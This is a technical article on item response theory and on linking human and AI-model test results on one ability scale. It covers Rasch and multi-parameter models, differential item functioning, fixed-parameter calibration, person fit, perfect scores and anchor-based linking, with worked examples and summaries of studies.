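# Linking human test-takers and AI models on one item response scale

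## How item response theory puts test-takers and questions on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the probability of a correct answer from the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the question, called an "item". Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, did the pioneering work in the 1950s and 1960s, and large exams such as the GRE and the GMAT rely on it today. IRT places test-takers and items on the same line. In the simpler versions, an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly. The distance between an item and a test-taker on this line is therefore meaningful. Many researchers now also fit IRT to benchmark results, with AI models as the test-takers. Placing people and AI models on the same line requires extra assumptions, which cause most of the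 difficulties.

Much of the interest comes from AI training, where people can't reliably supply correct answers to problems that are too hard for them. Researchers instead train an AI model on easier problems and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, recreated this situation on a small scale with MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with five difficulty levels. They gave their system worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so they trained an evaluator on the easy problems and used it to rank candidate solutions to the hard ones. A 34-billion-parameter model that chose among 1,024 candidates this way scored 52.5% on a 500-problem test covering all five levels. Current systems do far better on MATH, but researchers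 still use the design. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that learn from labels on an easy task and methods that use no labels. They found that none worked reliably on data with some of the awkward features of real problems, such as very few wrong answers to learn from.

In both studies the researchers could score the results because they knew the right answers to the hard problems. The experiments stand in for work on problems that no person has solved. If training on level 3 carries over to level 5, whether it also carries over to an unsolved problem depends on how much harder that problem is. The MATH levels can't measure that difference, because they rank problems without a unit and stop at 5.

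Training an AI model on questions of one difficulty seems to help less the further the test questions are from that difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used IRT to estimate the difficulty of every item in six benchmarks from the answers of more than 4,000 AI models per benchmark. They split each benchmark into ten bins by difficulty, trained on one bin and tested on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap grew, sometimes to the point where training left the AI model worse than before. Their difficulty estimates come only from AI answers, and for most benchmarks they correlate weakly or not at all with human-centred markers such as school grade or answer length. Those markers are only proxies for human difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how well the AI-based estimates match estimates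 from people's answers. A joint scale is appealing because a scale built only from AI answers doesn't include people, and one built only from human answers can't measure difficulty beyond the point where people stop succeeding.

### Two assumptions and the formula they force

In item response theory, θ is a test-taker's ability and $b$ is an item's difficulty. The first assumption is that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference θ − $b$, through some function Φ that rises as the difference grows. The second is that once the number of correct answers is known, knowing which items the test-taker got right adds no information about θ. People who report an AI model's accuracy as its ability make this second assumption, usually without noticing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, proves that these two assumptions leave only one possible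 shape for Φ.

The proof needs one further condition, local independence: once ability is given, success on one item has no bearing on success on another. The probability of a whole pattern of answers is then a product over items. With $y_j = 1$ for a correct answer to item $j$ and 0 for a wrong one, the logarithm of that product is

$$\sum_j y_j \log\frac{\Phi(\theta-b_j)}{1-\Phi(\theta-b_j)} \;+\; \sum_j \log\bigl(1-\Phi(\theta-b_j)\bigr).$$

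The second sum has the same value whichever items the test-taker got right. In the first sum, θ may appear only as a multiple of the total $\sum_j y_j$; otherwise the identity of the correct items would matter after all. So the log-odds of success on each item must equal $c\theta$ plus a constant for that item, with the same $c$ throughout. But the log-odds also depend on θ and $b_j$ only through their difference, and the only functions that meet both demands are straight lines. Choose the unit so that $c = 1$, fold any leftover constant into $b$, and the result is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

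$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The log-odds of success are now θ − $b$, and the unit of the scale is the logit. A gain of one logit in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e$, about 2.72, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73.

When two test-takers face the same item, the ratio of their odds of answering correctly is $e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$, which does not depend on the item's difficulty. So one can compare two test-takers who answered different items, as long as the difficulties of those items are known on one scale and the Rasch model fits the data.

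### Steeper items and lucky guesses

Real items differ in more than difficulty. On some, the chance of success climbs sharply with ability, while on others it creeps up. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a$ for each item, which sets the steepness:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

On a multiple-choice test even a hopeless candidate gets some items right, so the three-parameter model adds a floor $c$ (unrelated to the constant in the proof above):

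$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

With four options, $c$ is often near 0.25. This slightly changes the meaning of difficulty, because the probability of a correct answer at θ = $b$ is $(1+c)/2$, or 0.625 when $c$ = 0.25, rather than one half.

Suppose a person at θ = 0 and an AI model at θ = 2 both answer an easy item with $b$ = 0 and a hard one with $b$ = 2.

| Test-taker and item | Rasch | Two-parameter, $a$ = 2 | Three-parameter, $a$ = 1, $c$ = 0.25 |
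|---|---|---|---|
| Person (θ = 0), easy item ($b$ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Person (θ = 0), hard item ($b$ = 2) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| AI model (θ = 2), easy item ($b$ = 0) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AI model (θ = 2), hard item ($b$ = 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The AI model has the same probability of answering the hard item correctly as the person has on the easy one, whichever formula one picks. But the person's probability on the hard item is 2%, 12% or 34%, depending on the steepness and the floor. This dependence can make it hard to infer an item's difficulty from people's answers. A person at θ = 0 has a 2% chance on both an item with $b$ = 2 and $a$ = 2 and an item with $b$ = 4 and $a$ = 1. If everyone in the sample has about the same ability and almost all of them fail an item, their answers can't distinguish a fairly hard, steep item from a very hard, shallow one.

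Letting discrimination vary between items also has drawbacks. Under the two-parameter model, the gap in log-odds between two test-takers is $a(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, so the same difference in ability produces different gaps on items with different discriminations. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that the Rasch model's equal intervals come from the structure of the data, while the two-parameter model's are stipulated. The number of correct answers is also no longer enough to estimate θ, which depends instead on the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. An AI model whose one success is on an item with $a$ = 2 therefore gets a higher θ than another whose one success is on an item with $a$ = 0.5. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, use this point to argue that IRT brings its own theory of what capability is, in which equal accuracy need not mean equal ability.

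Followers of Rasch respond by dropping items that don't fit his model. Their critics answer that the two-parameter scale is good enough for ranking test-takers, and that dropping items loses information about which ones discriminate well. The critics seem right about ranking. But the dispute is still unresolved for anyone who needs distances on the scale, such as how far an unsolved problem lies beyond the solved ones.

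### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

Nothing in the formulas says where zero is. Pick any positive number $A$ and any number $B$, and replace θ by $A\theta + B$, $b$ by $Ab + B$ and $a$ by $a/A$. The quantity inside the exponential becomes

$$\frac{a}{A}\bigl[(A\theta+B)-(Ab+B)\bigr] = a(\theta-b),$$

which is what it was before. Every predicted probability stays the same, and no set of responses, however large, could favour one version over the other. With $A$ = 10 and $B$ = 100, the person and the easy item from the table sit at 100, the AI model and the hard item sit at 120, and a discrimination of 1 becomes 0.1. The person's chance on the hard item under the Rasch model is still 12%. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

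The Rasch model's unit is also a choice. Setting $a$ = 1 fixes the unit and leaves only the zero free. Briggs, in *IRT Scale Constraints Using the mirt Package*, fitted the same model in two different units to 1,000 examinees' answers to five items from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With $a$ held at 1, the abilities had a standard deviation of 0.76. Holding the standard deviation at 1 instead gave a common discrimination of 0.76.

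Calibration, the step of estimating item values from responses, always needs a convention to fix the scale. Most software sets the average ability of the group at hand to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Calibrating two groups separately therefore gives both a mean of 0, whatever their real abilities. Briggs shows this in *IRT Equating using mirt* with two simulated groups of 500 students, the second abler by construction (a mean of 0.5 instead of 0). The software reported a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both groups, and the difference in ability appeared in the item difficulties instead. One item that both groups answered had an estimated difficulty of 0.40 in the first calibration and −0.26 in the second, although its true difficulty was the same.

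If people and AI models are calibrated separately, an item could have difficulty 2 on the human scale and 0 on the AI scale because the average AI model in the sample is two logits abler than the average person. Comparing the raw numbers would be like comparing 20 °C with 68 °F and concluding that the second room is hotter. The two calibrations must first be linked by finding the $A$ and $B$ that convert one scale to the other. van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, proved that this kind of transformation is enough for the three-parameter model, as long as each calibration determines its parameter values uniquely. Under that condition, one $A$ and one $B$ relate the two sets of abilities and difficulties, the discriminations differ by the factor $A$, and the guessing floors are equal.

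### When an item treats the two groups differently

That result applies to one set of items that relate to ability in the same way in every group once the scales agree, a condition called measurement invariance. An item violates this condition when test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success on it, which is called differential item functioning (DIF). A real difference in ability between the groups is called impact. Both DIF and impact can produce a gap in raw scores, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

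In an invented example with three Rasch items, every person in the sample has θ = 0 and every AI model has θ = 1. The proportion of each group that answers an item correctly (the item's facility) therefore equals the probability from the formula.

| Item | $b$ for people | $b$ for AI models | Facility, people (θ = 0) | Facility, AI models (θ = 1) | A person at θ = 1 would score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
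| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

AI models do better than people on items 1 and 2. Neither item is biased, because a person with the same ability as the AI models would do just as well, so the whole gap is impact. Item 3 has DIF even though both groups get it right half the time, because at equal ability people succeed 73% of the time and AI models 50%. A researcher who compared the groups on item 3 alone would conclude that they were equally able, when the true gap, as measured by items 1 and 2, is one logit.

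In this example the DIF is uniform, meaning that people have the same advantage on the item, in logits, at every ability. If the item's discrimination differed between groups, the advantage would change with ability and could reverse.

The table includes two columns of true difficulties, which real studies don't have. Without those columns, one could explain the facilities equally well by saying that the groups are equal in ability and that items 1 and 2 both favour AI models.

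In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) describe invariance as an aspiration that holds when the statistical model is right, not as something IRT guarantees. They add that AI models are a far more mixed population than human examinees usually are. AI models differ in architecture, training data and optimisation procedure, and any of these differences could change how an item behaves from one family of AI models to the next. If DIF can arise between families of AI models, it would be surprising not to find it between people and AI models.

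### Three ways to join people and AI models

Researchers can hold the item values estimated from human answers fixed and estimate only the AI models' abilities. They can also calibrate the two groups separately and then compute $A$ and $B$ from anchor items, which both groups answered and which the researchers assume work the same way in both. A third method, concurrent calibration, fits all the responses at once, with one set of values for the shared items and a separate distribution of abilities for each group. *A Unified Approach to IRT Scale Linking and Scale Transformation*, a report from the Educational Testing Service, treats all three methods as restrictions on the item parameters of a single model. In that framework, researchers choose a method by deciding which item values to force into agreement, and how strictly.

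All three assume that one ability accounts for both groups' answers. If people solve an item by reasoning and AI models solve it by recall, there may be no single θ scale on which a person and a model can meaningfully be called equally able, whatever the values of $A$ and $B$.

Results for AI models alone are mixed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT to the answers of 192 language models on more than 5,000 safety questions. They found three dimensions rather than one, and some pairs of benchmarks ranked the models in opposite directions. Safety may be a hard test for a single scale, because refusing harmful requests conflicts with answering harmless ones. The evidence for a single scale is stronger for capabilities. Truong and colleagues cite an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models, in which one general factor accounted for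 66% of the variance across benchmarks. Even so, a general factor among AI models could differ from the general factor among people.

Local independence is also in some doubt. Jo and Wilson point out that human-derived theories of testing treat errors as random noise, whereas an AI model's errors can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the system prompt or the sampling settings. However, a researcher can put the same item to an AI model hundreds of times, with no memory between attempts, and so estimate its probability of success directly. Stanford AIMS Lab uses this to make the first assumption behind the Rasch model, that only θ − $b$ matters, testable on a table of AI models and items. People remember a question when they see it again, so researchers largely have to assume that it holds for the human half of a joint scale.

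## Scoring models with item values taken from human data

Exam authorities estimate the item values of their questions from the answers of thousands of people. The quickest way to put an AI model on a human scale is to give it one of these exams and keep the item values fixed. This method, called fixed-parameter calibration, works even with a single AI model, which is useful because there are few distinct AI models on which to calibrate items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that item values from tens or hundreds of AI models can be much less precise than values from a large human sample, and that testing the same AI model again doesn't add an independent test-taker.

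### From frozen item values to an ability

Researchers first calibrate the items on people, usually setting the human mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. They then freeze each item's $b$, $a$ and, if the formula has one, $c$. Finally, they collect an AI model's answers and look for the θ that best explains them. If $P_j(\theta)$ is the frozen curve for item $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of the whole set of answers is

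$$L(\theta)=\prod_j P_j(\theta)^{y_j}\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)^{1-y_j}.$$

Only θ is unknown. The value at which $L$ peaks is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Under the two-parameter model, the peak is where

$$\sum_j a_j y_j=\sum_j a_j P_j(\theta),$$

so the discriminations of the items answered correctly must add up to the total that the frozen curves predict.

Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* describes two Bayesian alternatives. Both start from a prior, an assumed distribution of abilities (usually the human one), and update it with the answers. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation takes the most probable θ in the updated distribution, and expected a posteriori (EAP) estimation takes the average. Both pull an AI model's θ towards the human average, most strongly when the test is short.

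In the invented example below, two AI models each get three of four items right.

| Item | $a$ | $b$ | AI model X | AI model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | right | right |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | right | right |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | wrong | right |

The discriminations of X's correct items add up to 3 and those of Y's to 4.5. Solving the equation gives θ = 1.66 for X and θ = 2.87 for Y. Under the Rasch model with the same difficulties, both would get 1.89, so the whole gap comes from the discriminations, which were estimated from human data. If item 4 separates strong people from weak ones but doesn't separate strong AI models from weak ones, Y's higher θ is an artefact. Any item that favours one group also biases θ.

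With a guessing floor, the weight of an item also depends on θ. In place of $a_j$, the weight becomes

$$a_j\,\frac{P_j-c_j}{P_j\,(1-c_j)}.$$

On a question with five options and $c$ = 0.2, a test-taker with a 90% chance of success gets 97% of the full weight, while one with a 25% chance gets a quarter of it. In effect, the formula treats a weak candidate's success on a very hard item as a probable guess, which is a sensible inference about a person. An AI model that solves hard problems but fails easy ones loses credit in the same way, even though it may not be guessing.

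### Crowd workers, eighth-graders and exam candidates

In an early study from language processing, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) examined textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They took 90 sentence pairs on which all five earlier annotators had agreed and 90 on which only four had. About 1,000 crowd workers labelled each set. They then dropped the pairs that fitted the formula badly or barely separated able workers from less able ones, leaving 124 of the 180. Pairs with different correct labels seemed to measure different abilities, so they gave each label its own scale.

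They scored one AI model, an older kind of neural network called an LSTM. On the unanimous entailment pairs, its θ was −0.13, around the 45th percentile of the workers, although it had labelled 96.5% of a larger set of such pairs correctly. The entailment pairs were so easy, with difficulties between −3.25 and −1.90, that the average worker also got nearly all of them right. On the less clear-cut contradiction pairs, the model's accuracy was only 78.9%, but its θ was 1.78, above 96% of workers.

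Lalor and colleagues also argued that a model's θ stays stable when the test gets harder. For pairs where neither sentence settles whether the other is true, θ was 0.42 on the easier set and 0.44 on the harder one, while accuracy fell from 88% to 83%. But they calibrated the two sets separately, so zero on each scale is the average ability of the workers who answered that set. The similar θ values are good evidence of stability only if the two groups of workers were about equally able.

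A percentile among crowd workers is also weak evidence of how a model compares with people in general. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, used a test with a much better defined human population. In 2011, TIMSS, an international assessment of mathematics and science, tested random samples of about 4,000 eighth-graders in each of 56 countries and regions. It released 88 mathematics questions along with their item values. Fang and colleagues used the three-parameter model for the 48 multiple-choice questions, the two-parameter model for 30 open questions, and an extension that allows partial credit for the other ten. They gave the questions to GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini-Pro-Vision, both now long superseded, under eleven slightly different sets of instructions. They graded the answers by hand with the official rubric, found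 the maximum-likelihood θ for each run, and averaged the eleven values, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

GPT-4 scored above every national average, both by percentage correct and by θ. Its lead over South Korea, the next best, was statistically significant by percentage correct, but the two confidence intervals overlapped when scores were given as θ. Gemini ranked eighth by percentage correct and seventh by θ. Switching to θ therefore changed the AI models' ranks little and mainly showed more uncertainty about them. The advantage over an ordinary benchmark is that "better than the average South Korean eighth-grader" has a definite meaning. However, Fang and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether a test validated only on people is valid for AI models.

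Brazil's university entrance exam, ENEM, allows an even closer imitation of human scoring. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, scored ten AI models with the official three-parameter item values. They used the exam authority's own method, EAP with a standard normal prior. The exam has 180 multiple-choice questions in four subject areas, and human candidates who sat the same versions got 39.8% right on average. Some of the results were:

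| AI model | Accuracy | θ |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4% | 2.74 |
| o1 | 91.7% | 2.25 |
| o4 Mini | 84.4% | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1% | 1.70 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 have almost the same accuracy, but their θ values differ by nearly half a human standard deviation. o4 Mini has almost the same θ as GPT-4o, although its accuracy is nearly ten percentage points higher.

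Taschetto and Fileto see this as a reason to prefer θ to accuracy, but the scores by subject make that less clear. In mathematics, the hardest area for people, DeepSeek R1 has a θ of 1.71 and GPT-4o has −0.30. In the human sciences, which people find easier, GPT-4o leads by 1.94 to 1.15. DeepSeek R1 therefore correctly answers many questions that most people get wrong, and misses questions that people often get right. The three-parameter formula probably discounts some of its correct mathematics answers as guesses, which would help explain its low overall θ, a number that would badly mislead anyone choosing an AI model for mathematics.

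The overall θ also has no official human counterpart. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023), an economics paper that uses ENEM data, explains that the Brazilian authority scores each subject separately and that the fraction of questions candidates answer correctly accounts for most of the variation in their scores. For people, then, the choice between θ and accuracy usually changes little. Ten AI models are too few for a firm comparison, but the choice makes a large difference for some of them, which suggests that their patterns of right and wrong answers differ from people's.

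Many tests publish no item values, only the percentage of students who answered each question correctly. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, used such percentages for 489 questions from NAEP, the American national assessment of school students. They set each question's difficulty to $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, where $p$ is the proportion of students who answered it correctly. With those difficulties fixed, they estimated each AI model's θ and converted it to a percentile among students in the grade tested. Llama 3.1 70B, one of eleven AI models, was at or above the 96th percentile in mathematics for grades 4, 8 and 12.

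The shortcut is exact only if every student has an ability of 0. Srivatsa and colleagues assume elsewhere that abilities have a standard deviation of 1, so the difficulties should be about 18% further from zero. A question that 20% of students get right would have a difficulty of about 1.64, but their formula gives 1.39. The percentiles are therefore approximate, though an error of this size wouldn't lower a strong AI model's percentile to that of an average student.

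Equal θ doesn't make an AI model resemble a typical person either. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024) kept the Rasch difficulties of 20 college algebra questions fixed and scored 150 sets of answers from each of six AI models. GPT-4's average θ was 0.00, the same as that of the American college students whose answers had been used to estimate the difficulties. But the students' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.98, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4's repeated attempts.

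### Checking the pattern behind the score

The estimation procedure gives a θ for almost any pattern of answers, including patterns that few people would produce. Person fit is how closely a test-taker's answers match the pattern that the item values predict.

Under the Rasch model, among patterns with the same number of correct answers, a pattern's probability is proportional to $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the difficulties of the correct items. In the four-item example, $S$ is 0 for AI model X and 3 for AI model Y, so X's pattern is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as Y's for a test-taker of any ability.

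A simpler measure, $G$, counts the pairs of items in which the test-taker got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. X has no such pairs. Y has three, the maximum possible for its score, because it missed item 1 and solved the three harder items.

In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) used $G$ and three related statistics to look for students who cheat with chatbots. Their data came from 931 high-school students who answered 22 chemistry questions and more than 4,800 applicants who answered 20 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam. They ran ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each on both tests, then mixed each chatbot's answers with the students' so that 5% of the test-takers were chatbots. On all four statistics, all three chatbots fitted the expected pattern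 significantly worse than the students did. The chatbots also differed from one another.

When chatbots made up 25% of the test-takers, most of the differences were no longer significant. Sample size may be part of the reason, because Strugatski and Alexandron raised the share by cutting the number of students from 380 to 60. Their statistics also take the order of item difficulty from the combined data instead of using item values fixed from human data, so a larger share of chatbots makes chatbot answers look more normal. Ranking the items by human answers alone would remove this effect.

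The misfit may be due more to the test conditions than to how the chatbots reason. Both tests included questions with images, which chatbots of that generation often misread, and the researchers asked for final answers without any working. Whatever the cause, the misfit is still a problem for anyone who uses θ to predict which questions a chatbot will get right.

Researchers can test fit more directly when an AI model gives a probability for each answer option. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) treated each AI model as a single imaginary test-taker and compared its probability of a correct answer on each item with the probability on the human curve. The 18 AI models they tested were overconfident, and rescaling the probabilities only partly corrected this.

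Song and Hong (2026) also found that answers were too predictable in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, which used a much larger human sample. They calibrated 14 items on 6,245 Korean adults with a version of the Rasch model for ordered answer categories. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answer as 1,300 invented people who matched the population in age, education, region and sex. With item values fixed at the human estimates, the invented people averaged 2.42 logits higher than real people on the seven items about computers and 0.85 logits higher on the seven about mobile devices.

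The items ask respondents how far they agree that they can do things like scan for malware without help, so these shifts reflect self-reported skill rather than ability. "Difficulty" here means how much skill people must claim before they agree. The AI model claimed too much skill for the people it simulated. Among real adults aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% chose the lowest category for every computer item, while none of their simulated counterparts did.

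Song and Hong measured fit for each item across all respondents, using a statistic called infit:

$$\text{infit}_j=\frac{\sum_i (x_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{\sum_i V_{ij}}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, and $E_{ij}$ and $V_{ij}$ are the mean and variance that the frozen human values predict for it. An infit near 1 means that the answers vary about as much as predicted. For 12 of the 14 items, the invented respondents had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68, so they answered more predictably than people of the same measured skill would, which psychometricians call overfit. The other two items, both about malware, had values of 1.46 and 1.78 because the AI model treated malware scanning as much harder than people do. Cronbach's α, the usual measure of how consistent a test's items are with each other, was close to the human value throughout and did not reveal either kind of misfit.

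Chatbots broke the expected order of difficulty in one study and were too predictable in another. An AI model can easily show both patterns if it gives nearly the same answer to a given item every time but has difficulty with different items than people do.

### When an AI model gets everything right

The maximum-likelihood method gives no finite estimate of θ for a perfect score. With no wrong answers, $L(\theta)$ is the product of the success probabilities, which all keep rising with θ, so it has no peak. On the four two-parameter items above, the probability of a perfect score is 0.70 at θ = 3, 0.94 at θ = 5 and 0.996 at θ = 10. Wright (1986), a leading follower of Rasch, noted that the mathematical value of a perfect score is infinity and that the sensible response is to "give harder items". SAS's *The IRT Procedure* explains that some software gives no maximum-likelihood score in this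 case.

The Bayesian methods give a finite θ, but it depends heavily on the prior. For a perfect score on the same four items, MAP estimation gives θ = 1.8 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and about 2.7 if it has a standard deviation of 2. In the ENEM study, o3 answered every human sciences question correctly and got a θ of 2.69 in that subject. This estimate is finite only because EAP estimation uses a prior, here a distribution of abilities meant for Brazilian exam candidates.

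Another method, weighted likelihood estimation, corrects for bias in the maximum-likelihood estimate. Magis and Verhelst proved that it always gives a finite θ. For a perfect score, θ depends only on the items, so every AI model that gets everything right receives the same θ. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, a guide to such methods, says they assume that people are given only tests that suit them. Under that assumption, a perfect score means an ability only slightly beyond the test's range. The assumption is reasonable for a pupil whose teacher picked the test, but poor for an AI model that researchers gave the test because it happened to have human item values.

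Even below a perfect score, a single answer can change the ability estimate a lot. Suppose a test has 50 Rasch items, all with $b$ = 0. Going from 25 correct answers to 26 raises the maximum-likelihood θ by 0.08, but going from 48 to 49 raises it by 0.71, from 3.18 to 3.89. One question with a wrong answer key could therefore affect the estimates more than real differences between AI models do. An AI model with a true θ of 4 would get all 50 right about 40% of the time, and one with a θ of 6 would do so 88% of the time. If both get a perfect score, the test can't distinguish them.

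In the human sciences section of ENEM, o1 and o3 Mini each answered 44 of 45 questions correctly (97.8%), but θ was 1.96 for o1 and 2.46 for o3 Mini. The half-unit gap depends on which question each model missed.

Recent AI models reach this ceiling easily on school tests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, scored eight AI configurations on 15 fraction-subtraction questions, using item values from 536 middle-school students. Although each configuration was asked to predict a typical examinee's answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly in 64.4% of its attempts. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning switched on had the highest average θ, at 1.40 human standard deviations above the mean. This score doesn't establish the limit of what DeepSeek can do with fractions, because the test probably has too few hard questions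 to place any test-taker much higher.

### Why the difficulties stop where people stop

Fixed-parameter calibration works best when an AI model misses a fair number of items and its mistakes look like those of people with the same θ. Its θ then usefully predicts how it will do on other items from the same human-calibrated pool. The model's θ may even be higher than anyone's in the human sample, provided it still misses enough of the hardest items.

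But item difficulties come from human responses, so an AI model with a θ of 4 doesn't create items with a difficulty of 4. If everyone in the sample fails an item, no finite difficulty fits best, just as no finite θ fits best for a test-taker who gets everything right. The probability that the whole sample fails keeps rising as $b$ rises, which leaves no value to freeze for scoring models. When almost everyone fails, the estimate depends on very few correct answers. If 1,000 people all have θ = 0 and two of them solve a Rasch item, its estimated difficulty is 6.2. If only one solves it, the estimate is 6.9, and that single success could be luck.

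Researchers must leave such an item out of an AI model's score, even if the model solves it, because without a frozen curve they have no $P_j(\theta)$ to put into the likelihood. The human-calibrated scale also stays the same however many AI models solve the item. To give the item a finite difficulty, researchers would have to let AI answers influence the item values, which fixed-parameter calibration rules out.

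## Joining separate human and model calibrations through shared items

Calibrating the AI models separately allows item values to be estimated from their answers without changing the values estimated from people. In the anchor design, people answer one set of items, AI models answer another, and both groups answer a smaller set of anchor items. After the separate calibrations, each anchor item has two estimated difficulties, one from each group, and comparing them across the anchor items gives the $A$ and $B$ that link the scales.

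This design suits groups of very different ability, because neither group has to take the other's whole test. People could answer 60 school exam questions, AI models could answer 60 competition problems, and both could answer 15 items of intermediate difficulty. The $A$ and $B$ estimated from those 15 items also convert the difficulties of the 60 competition problems, which no person in the study has seen. Exam boards use the same design to compare cohorts who sit different versions of a test.

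One can also link calibrations through shared test-takers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a benchmark split into subsets, each calibrated separately. The same AI models answer every subset, so their abilities link the calibrations. But no test-taker is both a person and an AI model, so linking the two groups normally has to rely on the items.

### Computing A and B from the anchors

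If an anchor works the same way in both groups, its true values on the two scales satisfy

$$b_{\text{human}} = A\,b_{\text{AI}} + B, \qquad a_{\text{human}} = \frac{a_{\text{AI}}}{A},$$

and abilities convert in the same way as difficulties. Estimated values satisfy these equations only roughly, so researchers need a rule for choosing the best $A$ and $B$. Mean/sigma linking matches the average and the standard deviation (SD) of the anchor difficulties:

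$$A = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(b_{\text{human}})}{\mathrm{SD}(b_{\text{AI}})}, \qquad B = \bar b_{\text{human}} - A\,\bar b_{\text{AI}}.$$

Mean/mean linking uses the same formula for $B$ but takes $A$ from the average discriminations:

$$A = \frac{\bar a_{\text{AI}}}{\bar a_{\text{human}}}.$$

In an invented example with five anchors, the human difficulties have a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.71, while the AI difficulties have a mean of −1.5 and an SD of 0.57.

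| Anchor | $b$ from people | $b$ from AI models | AI value after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.0 |

Mean/sigma linking gives $A$ = 1.25 and $B$ = 0 − 1.25 × (−1.5) = 1.875, so an AI model at 0 on its own scale is at 1.875 on the human scale. If each calibration sets its own group's mean to 0 and SD to 1, as is usual, the average AI model is 1.875 human standard deviations above the average person, and the standard deviation of ability is 1.25 times as large among AI models as among people.

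With the Rasch model and $a$ = 1 in both calibrations, $A$ must be 1 and only $B$ is estimated. In the example, $B$ would be 1.5 and the converted anchors would run from −0.8 to 0.8 instead of −1 to 1. The AI model at 0 would sit at 1.5 rather than 1.875. A mismatch like this in the anchors' spread suggests that a logit doesn't mean the same thing in the two groups.

It is hard to predict which group's difficulties will be more spread out. Zhou and colleagues expect difficulties estimated from AI answers to bunch together when the simulated examinees vary too little. Song and Hong found the opposite when they calibrated their digital-skills questionnaire on AI answers alone. The malware-scanning item was 5.6 logits above the average item on one scale and 8.7 on the other, three to four times the range of the human difficulties. Song and Hong attribute the wider spread to how predictable the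 AI model's answers were.

An error in $A$ matters more for some test-takers than for others. Substituting the formula for $B$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{human}} = \bar b_{\text{human}} + A\,(\theta_{\text{AI}} - \bar b_{\text{AI}}),$$

a line that pivots on the average anchor. In the example, an error of 0.1 in $A$ moves an AI model at 0 by 0.15 and an AI model at 2 by 0.35. The conversion is therefore least certain for the ablest AI models and the hardest items, including any that no person solves.

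### Matching curves instead of averages

Mean/sigma linking is sensitive to a single badly estimated anchor. Suppose nearly all the AI models solve the easiest anchor, and its difficulty on the AI scale is estimated as −2.7 instead of −2.3. $A$ falls to 1.03 and $B$ to 1.62. An AI model at 0 on the AI scale then drops from 1.875 to 1.62 on the human scale, and one at 2 drops from 4.38 to 3.68.

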